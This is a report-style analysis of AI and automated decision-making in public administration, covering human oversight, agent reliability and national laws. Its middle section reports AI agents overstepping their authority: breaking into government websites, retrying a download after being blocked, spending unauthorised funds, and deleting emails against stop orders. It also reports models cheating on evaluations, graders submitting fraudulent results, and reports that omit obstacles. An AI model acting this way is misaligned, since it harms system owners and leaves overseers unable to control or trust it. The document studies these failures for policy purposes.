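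The file may also lack the facts that would make a case look absurd. The Ombudsman found that the private employment companies working with job seekers passed on thin, generic records. Between July and September 2024, 61% of findings that a person could not meet her obligations rested on something she had only just disclosed. A model that read only the file would have missed it. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) recounts how Indiana replaced caseworker interviews with online forms and a call centre, and refusals of benefits rose by 50%. An AI system could also conduct interviews, but a person would have to be willing to tell it about her illness or her violent partner.

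The Veterans Affairs tool weakens the reply further, because it could exercise judgment and still produced a price that should have looked absurd. It is only moderate evidence against better systems, since it used an older model that received only part of each document and had no way to check anything. But its builder made those choices, and an agency in a hurry could make them again with a newer model.

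In Australia, too, people had noticed the problems. Lawyers had warned about Robodebt before it started, and a tribunal member had explained the error in 2017. DEWR kept cancelling payments for almost ten months after its own advisers raised the problem. An AI system that flagged the woman's debt as doubtful would have sent its warning to the same departments, so it would have protected her only if it could also hold back the letter until someone responded.

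## Does a human reviewer prevent such errors?

The usual remedy for errors like these is to have a person approve each decision before it takes effect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it.

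Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works. He argues that people usually can't supervise algorithms well enough to prevent harm. In his view, the promise of oversight also makes flawed tools look safe, so governments adopt systems they should have fixed or rejected.

### Officials made the decisions in the Dutch scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The officials did not learn why an application had a high score.

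Under the rules they applied, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit from a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs. A family that had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it because of a missing receipt for €300. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could consider the circumstances.

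Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some families lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

Checking files one at a time could not have corrected the bias in the selection. Suppose the model sends 10% of non-Dutch families and 2% of Dutch families to officials, who treat both groups alike and wrongly demand repayment in 10% of the cases they see. Then 1% of non-Dutch families and 0.2% of Dutch families receive a wrongful demand, so non-Dutch families are still five times as likely to be harmed.

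Officials also did a good deal of harm without the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Replacing the model with officials would therefore probably not have prevented the scandal. An official's signature gives little protection if the official doesn't know why the computer chose a case, applies a rule without exceptions and expects to find fraud.

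### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A benefits officer may overlook a problem because the software raised no alert, or follow its recommendation to refuse a claim even though a payslip in the file contradicts it. In one study Green cites, London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that people rely on software more when a task is complex or time is short, and less when they must answer to others for the decision.

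People can also reject good advice, a mistake called algorithm aversion. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may only replace one kind of error with another, because they still need to recognise when the machine is wrong.

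Long use of automation makes it harder for a reviewer to catch errors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of an automated system lose practice at the task, but must take over when something unusual happens and they need the most skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this loss of skill at four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

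Reviewers can also become less attentive. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers and missed even obvious mistakes when the tools later made them. He gives no figures for the size of the effect.

A more reliable machine can make its reviewer less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

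### A thousand approvals a day

Suppose an official has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has about 29 seconds for each. That may be enough to check a number plate on a parking fine, but not to read a tenant's letter and compare it with the statute.

Suppose also that 1% of the machine's decisions are wrong, and that the reviewer catches half of these but objects to 5% of the correct ones.

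| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She objects | 5 | about 50 | about 55 |
| She approves | 5 | about 940 | about 945 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The reviewer has halved the number of wrong decisions, but only about one in eleven of her objections is right. If a manager tells her the outcome of each objection, she will learn that the machine is nearly always right when they disagree. She may then stop objecting, and the five errors she used to catch will get through too.

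Her objections also create work. If a colleague needs ten minutes to look into each one, 55 objections will take more than nine hours. An understaffed agency has a strong reason to discourage them.

Improving the machine makes her objections even less reliable. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong and she performs as before, she will still raise about 50 objections a day but catch an error only every other day, so about one objection in a hundred will be right.

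### What happens in experiments

In 2023, the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments run in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert.

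In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. The researchers called this selective adherence. Reviewers who behave this way will let through the errors that match their prejudices.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and did not find this pattern. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect may fade over time. None of the experiments showed that people check advice well, since people may also trust human experts too much.

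Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether reviewers would resist a system they knew to be biased. The lead researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The team first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to return. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if they chose well.

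About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others received advice from one of two AI systems, a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women, while those with the fair system treated the sexes about equally. Those with the generic system discriminated against women and Italians, even though the professionals often ignored the advice. When a system graded one candidate clearly higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, which was too rarely to earn more from the advice.

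The generic system was also the more accurate of the two, so participants who refused to discriminate risked losing money. An official with a daily target may face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary of the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

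The most recent experiment gives some reason for optimism. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries, the cadets came closer to trusting the algorithm as much as it deserved.

The researchers think the cadets' education in AI and military decision-making may explain this, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers who faced no real danger. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to trust the computer, so the content of training probably matters more than the amount.

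The best evidence that oversight can work comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, where a technical fault made the family screening tool show wrong scores for some families. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records, so they had their own grounds for doubting a score, whereas the Dutch officials had no explanation of their system's scores.

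Explaining the algorithm may not be enough, however. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent may ask for approval many times during one task. If the agent handling the late housing benefit claim asked before each of five steps, the official's 1,000 approvals would cover only 200 such claims.

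Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how users in this position develop "approval fatigue" and stop checking closely what they approve. To judge a request properly, an official must know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. The agent produces this information faster than she can read it, and its account of its actions may mislead her. The paper cites research in which even experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

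The three authors also fear that tired reviewers will make future agents harder to supervise. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems. If reviewers tend to approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of them, and later reviewers will find errors harder to notice.

Their argument is plausible but not yet well tested. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence comes from users' reports of their own loss of attention. Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people a result to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as part of a longer plan. Officials may well learn which requests deserve attention, but they could also adapt by approving everything, which would look just as efficient until something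 went wrong.

### Giving reviewers a better chance

An agency could make review more effective by having the official record her own decision before she sees the machine's. Green cites studies in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because it stops the machine's answer from influencing hers. Explaining the machine's recommendations is less promising, since Green found studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. The agency would also have to send the official fewer cases, because nobody can form an independent view of a tenant's letter in 29 seconds.

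Suppose it sends her only the 50 cases most likely to be wrong. She now has almost ten minutes for each. If all ten errors are among them, she might catch eight and wrongly object to two other cases, so eight of her ten objections would be right. But if the selection includes only five of the errors and she catches four, she will stop fewer errors than when she skimmed all 1,000 cases. So the selection has to be good, and the systems Afane and colleagues tested often failed to notice that a file was incomplete.

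The agency can also test her attention with planted errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the agency adds 20 known errors to the 1,000 cases and she still catches half of all errors, about 23% of her objections will be right instead of 9%. She will have more reason to trust her own judgment, and the agency can estimate how many real errors she misses.

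Planted errors could still make reviewers seem more reliable than they are if they are easier to spot than real errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge staff instead of improving the process. They recommend using a missed error as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or more training. Rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work would also help them keep their skills.

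A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists common assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong, including that operators have the authority to decide and the means to override the system. If approving takes one click but objecting requires a written justification, a busy official will usually approve. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove output targets that punish careful checking, and would bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

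Even a careful reviewer with enough time can't see a pattern that appears only across thousands of files. Someone else has to compare the results for different groups, perhaps by auditing samples.

Green would require much of this work before an agency could use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suited the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight worked. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved both. This would be slow, and an agency eager to automate might test its own reviewers too leniently. But before relying on reviewers to catch errors, the agency would have to measure whether they could.

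### Is a weak check better than none?

Green's best example of oversight making a tool look safe is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about errors and bias in a risk score called COMPAS, but it allowed judges to consult the score when sentencing because they could use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it has to be reliable.

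Green shows that courts and agencies use human oversight to defend their tools. But they might have kept the tools even if nobody had promised oversight, since they would still have wanted to save money and decide cases faster. His claim that oversight policies legitimise bad tools is probably true in some cases, but he hasn't shown how often.

He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. In the example of 1,000 approvals, removing the reviewer would raise the number of wrong decisions that take effect from five to ten, but would spare about 50 people a needless delay. If a family could lose its home because of a wrong decision and a delay lasts a few days, the agency should keep even this weak check. For parking permits, it might do better to drop the check and spend the money correcting mistakes that people report.

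Removing reviewers would improve accuracy if their objections usually made decisions worse, as Green says they often do. But in the Dane County bail trial, following the risk score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge made. Results from one office may not apply to another, so an agency has to compare its own system with and without reviewers.

If the reviewers catch almost no mistakes, the agency should stop telling the public that a person checks each decision. Their failure would not make the system safe to run alone, because the system would make just as many mistakes without them. If the agency approved the system only because it expected reviewers to catch those mistakes, it no longer has a good reason to use the system.

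## Do today's AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

When reviewers miss mistakes, a government has to rely more on the agent itself. The agent can fail by doing the task badly, for example by misreading the tenant's hospital dates and refusing her claim. It can also fail by exceeding its authority, even if its decision is correct. Suppose the housing office lets the agent read only the tenant's own file, but the agent opens her sister's tax records to check her story about childcare.

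More capable models do poor work less often, but they don't necessarily stay within their authority more often. A stronger agent may find a way into a locked database where a weaker one would give up.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to settle a claim, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If a single mistake spoils the claim, the chance of getting it right is:

**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61**

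An office that tested each step separately would see a 99% success rate, and might be surprised when four in ten claims went wrong.

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 50 steps succeed | Spoiled claims per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 395 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49 |
| 99.98% | 99% | 10 |

To get 99% of claims right, the agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If it corrected half of them, its effective success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.5%, and it would get 78% of claims right instead of 61%. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems.

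### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Both horizons describe how hard a task is rather than how long an agent works on it, as agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

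Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

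The 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon. However, the margins of error overlap so much that the reversal may be due to chance.

If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual 80% horizon is even shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agency could therefore find out which kinds of case its agent reliably gets right, but the agent's errors on the kinds it consistently gets wrong would be correlated.

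METR warns against over-interpreting its figures. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, including the 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. The tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work. METR (2026) also found that correcting one mistake in its analysis cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

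Cheating distorts the results too. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate, according to Metavert. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither number.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that figure is for a 50% success rate, and the gap between the task lengths at 50% and 80% success hasn't changed, Astra would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person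 about four to ten hours.

The models did worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a tenant had a "good reason" is much simpler than either task, but a computer can't check that answer either.

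Agents appear less capable in records of real work inside AI companies than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing some of the code that runs OpenAI's models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures may understate how well agents would do in a benefits office, because AI research is probably harder to specify than a benefit claim.

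A closer comparison is a benchmark of office analysis, which tests whether a model can pick the right figures out of spreadsheets and reports. One question asks what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, and an official who asked a question only once could not tell which group it belonged to.

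METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. But the benefits agent that Ilves and colleagues propose would have to be right more than 97% of the time, and an agency can learn very little from an 80% horizon about whether an agent could be that accurate.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

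Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, rated the impact as low. But a civil servant could easily have given an agent the same assignment, and the instruction to research medical spending did not include permission to break in.

People responded far more slowly than the agent acted. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, exactly three months after it happened.

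By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. That day, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. A government that reviews an agent's actions only afterwards would likewise miss a breach if it didn't know there was anything to review.

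Faster detection is possible. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, and that this had let it warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases.

### What else the developers disclosed

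OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches while reviewing old runs, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents took actions their users did not intend. Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, according to Information Age.

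Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site blocked its first request. Another AI model, which OpenAI had assigned to grade the work, marked some of the answers correct and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

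Scoring programs that miss cheating could make future agents worse. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argues that they reward the result of the cheating, which makes the same methods more likely next time. AI graders can also misbehave. On 6 October, a model OpenAI had assigned to check an evaluation tried to upload fraudulent reports of its results. An agency that wanted one AI agent to supervise another would therefore have to test both.

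After an agent spent funds from an account it had no permission to use, OpenAI concluded that a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm" for the owner's permission (quoted in Tom's Guide, *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*). Officials with discretion also weigh likely harm, but only to choose among actions the law permits, whereas the agent used its estimate of harm to decide whether it needed permission at all. An AI agent handling benefits claims that did the same might read a stranger's medical file because it expected nobody to mind.

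An agent can also exceed its authority because it loses track of an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. It had followed this procedure for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the material. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop. Yue was an expert human on the loop, but she couldn't intervene from her phone and had to run to her computer.

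### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a large improvement, but on a single test that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

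In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also attributes the decision to safety concerns. A good score for one model therefore does not guarantee that its successor will be as obedient, so an agency would have to repeat its tests every time a supplier updated the model.

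OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so its decision is more persuasive than a general warning about risk. The decision also suggests that testing can catch a bad model before release.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, according to passages from OpenAI's safety documentation quoted by TheZvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An official who reads only the agent's final report may therefore miss that it was refused and tried something else. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them than in actual use.

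### Would an agent in a government office behave better?

Many of these incidents happened under conditions a benefits office would avoid. The models were often unreleased, some ran without their normal safeguards, and developers gave several of them tasks that were hard or impossible to complete by permitted means. An agent that can finish its work with the records it has been given has less reason to look elsewhere.

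The incidents are also few compared with the number of runs. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age, and even 1,000 breaches in a billion runs would be a rate of one in a million. That rate probably understates the danger, because many runs may have given the agent no opportunity to break a rule, and the automated graders missed some violations.

Agents overstep their authority much more often in deliberate tests. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents did so in 19.2% of thousands of test runs, SmarterArticles reports. That rate depends on which tasks the researchers chose and how much they tempted the agent to overstep, so agents wouldn't necessarily overstep in one of every five office tasks.

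Evidence from businesses is mixed. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises said they had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The survey counted a company that saw this once in a million tasks the same as one that saw it daily. All major American banks use AI agents, and none had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face by late November, according to *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Business Standard, 2026). But several banks have restricted which systems their agents can reach and how long they can work, so the restrictions may have done more to prevent incidents than the agents' own good behaviour.

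Some government tools provide little evidence about whether AI agents stay within their authority, because the tools have almost no means of exceeding it. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*, for example, describes a search tool based on an OpenAI model and tested by Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs. The tool summarises public information and cannot reach internal systems. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark includes government work, but it measures how well an agent does the work, so an agent could score well and still open files it had no permission to read.

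Better evidence would come from agents that handle real cases with their normal safeguards on and have access to records they could misuse. The agency using them would need to count both the tasks and the breaches, and have someone other than the supplier check the count. The UAE's control tower records every action the country's federal AI agents take, and could provide these figures if the government published them.

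An agent would need a long record without breaches to show that it stays within its authority. If it handled 3,000 claims without a breach, and the checkers would have noticed one, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. In a system that decides a million claims a year, there could still be up to 1,000 breaches a year. The 3,000 claims would also have to resemble the claims the agent handled later, whereas Yue's test inbox did not resemble the inbox her agent worked on later.

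## Does the law let a machine exercise a public power?

An AI agent could stay within its technical permissions and still have no legal power to refuse anyone a benefit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocols agents now use can show that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

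Countries differ widely on whether a government can give a machine a public power. In Austria, a person generally has to approve every decision an authority issues. Australian statutes can treat a computer's output as the minister's own decision.

### Where people keep the choice

According to a ministerial draft published by the Austrian Parliament, section 18(3) of Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act requires a human to approve decisions made under the act. Some special statutes let the state act before anyone applies, for example to pay family allowance, and the draft notes that this can make benefits easier to get.

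Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative decisions if a law permits automation for that kind of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is leeway in applying an undefined legal concept. Some legal systems distinguish it from discretion, and the courts review it only in part.

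Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's chapter on automated decisions, *Germany* (2026), explains that the legislature wanted to warn authorities against automating too freely, and to choose the suitable procedures itself instead of leaving the choice to the administration. Few procedures have qualified so far. The chapter's examples are broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration.

The ban has large gaps. Germany's tax and social security codes don't mention discretion, and allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. An official handles a tax return if a risk system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer requests it in a special section of the form. Seven German states copied section 35a, but Bavaria left out its restrictions in 2022. Bavarian authorities must instead check their algorithms regularly and offer people advice and hearings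 offline.

The ban also doesn't clearly cover every difficult judgment. A phrase such as "prevailing public interest" is hard to turn into code, but the courts can fully review how an authority applies it, so it may leave no margin of assessment. Some scholars think section 35a should also keep computers from applying such phrases, though its legislative history doesn't support this view. An authority's internal guidelines on how its staff should use their discretion are another borderline case. If the guidelines settle the outcome, a computer may be able to apply them.

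Finland's law grew out of complaints by taxpayers about incorrect tax decisions. According to Hirvonen (2022), the parliamentary ombudsman's office criticised the tax authority's fully automated process because it had no appropriate and precise basis in legislation. The office also questioned whether any official was accountable. Parliament responded with rules that came into force on 1 May 2023.

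Under section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, a computer may decide a matter alone if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration. According to Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support*, a page of the public employment service, it may also do so if an official has already considered the parts that require it. The second option makes the Finnish rule more flexible than the German one. In the housing benefit example, an official could accept the tenant's reason for applying late, and software could then calculate and issue the award without anyone reviewing the case again.

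Finnish agencies must write the processing rules for automated decisions in advance. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, doesn't use learning AI in its automated decisions. *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Legal Register Centre, also describes relying on predefined rules and adds that a person takes over any matter that doesn't meet the conditions. Agencies also have to tell people when a computer decided their case. Traficom sends every request for a review to an official. Finnish Customs may let a computer grant such a request, but only an official may decide against the customer.

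### France, Sweden and Australia

French law restricts the types of algorithm an authority may use more than the types of decision it may automate. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council allowed authorities to assess a person's situation by algorithm alone, using criteria set in advance. But an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval can't be the sole basis of a decision about an individual. The Council reasoned that the authority must be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled that person's case. If the person appeals, the authority can't rely on the algorithm alone again.

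A large language model would probably pass the test about revising its own rules, because its parameters normally stay fixed between updates. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle, since the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority's decisions to be made by one official alone, by several together, or automatically. The provision has applied since July 2018, and it doesn't exclude discretion or learning systems. It was meant to make clear that an agency doesn't need a special statute for each automated procedure. In 2022 parliament extended the permission to most decisions by municipal boards. But an agency must still give reasons and hear the people affected, and EU data protection law still applies.

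Australia has no general rule of this kind. Individual statutes, such as the Migration Act 1958, let a minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law then treats as the minister's own. The purpose is certainty, so that nobody can challenge a visa decision merely because no official considered it.

Without such a provision, the output may not be a legal decision. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter, generated from a template, offering to settle his debt, including interest, for about A$839,000. He borrowed money and paid, but the office later demanded more interest and argued that nobody had decided to waive it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court agreed by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that the official who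 keyed in the details had not made up his mind to waive the interest. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought this idea of a decision no longer suited a government that relied so much on computers.

Requiring human thought doesn't always protect the citizen. In Pintarich, a taxpayer who had relied on an official letter lost his case because a computer had produced it.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, including clear routes to review and published rules and algorithms. The government accepted the idea, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on it from November 2024 to January 2025, but Parliament had not passed a general statute by the end of 2025. Under a narrower change that takes effect on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies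 how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. This will help people find out that an agency uses automation, but it doesn't specify which choices a computer may make.

### When does a human signature count?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise the decision and provide suitable safeguards. Governments mostly rely on the last exception, and Traficom describes Finland's 2023 rules as the national legal basis that the GDPR requires.

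An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced the score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have escaped Article 22 because the bank formally made the decision.

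The same reasoning could apply to a benefits officer who routinely follows an AI system's proposals. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that the Court replaced an objective question, whether a human took part, with a vague one about how much the human influenced the result. An officer who follows 995 of 1,000 proposals may be approving them without reading, or she may have read every file and found only five mistakes. A claimant would find it hard to prove which without evidence of how long she spent and what she examined.

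German politicians and experts are arguing about this problem now. In August, the federal government sent parliament a bill on AI in migration administration, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesregierung, 2026). It would let authorities train AI systems on applicants' data and use software to check doubtful claims against public information on the internet. The government promises that staff will remain fully responsible for examining and deciding each case, and the bill requires them to assess the results of every internet check by hand.

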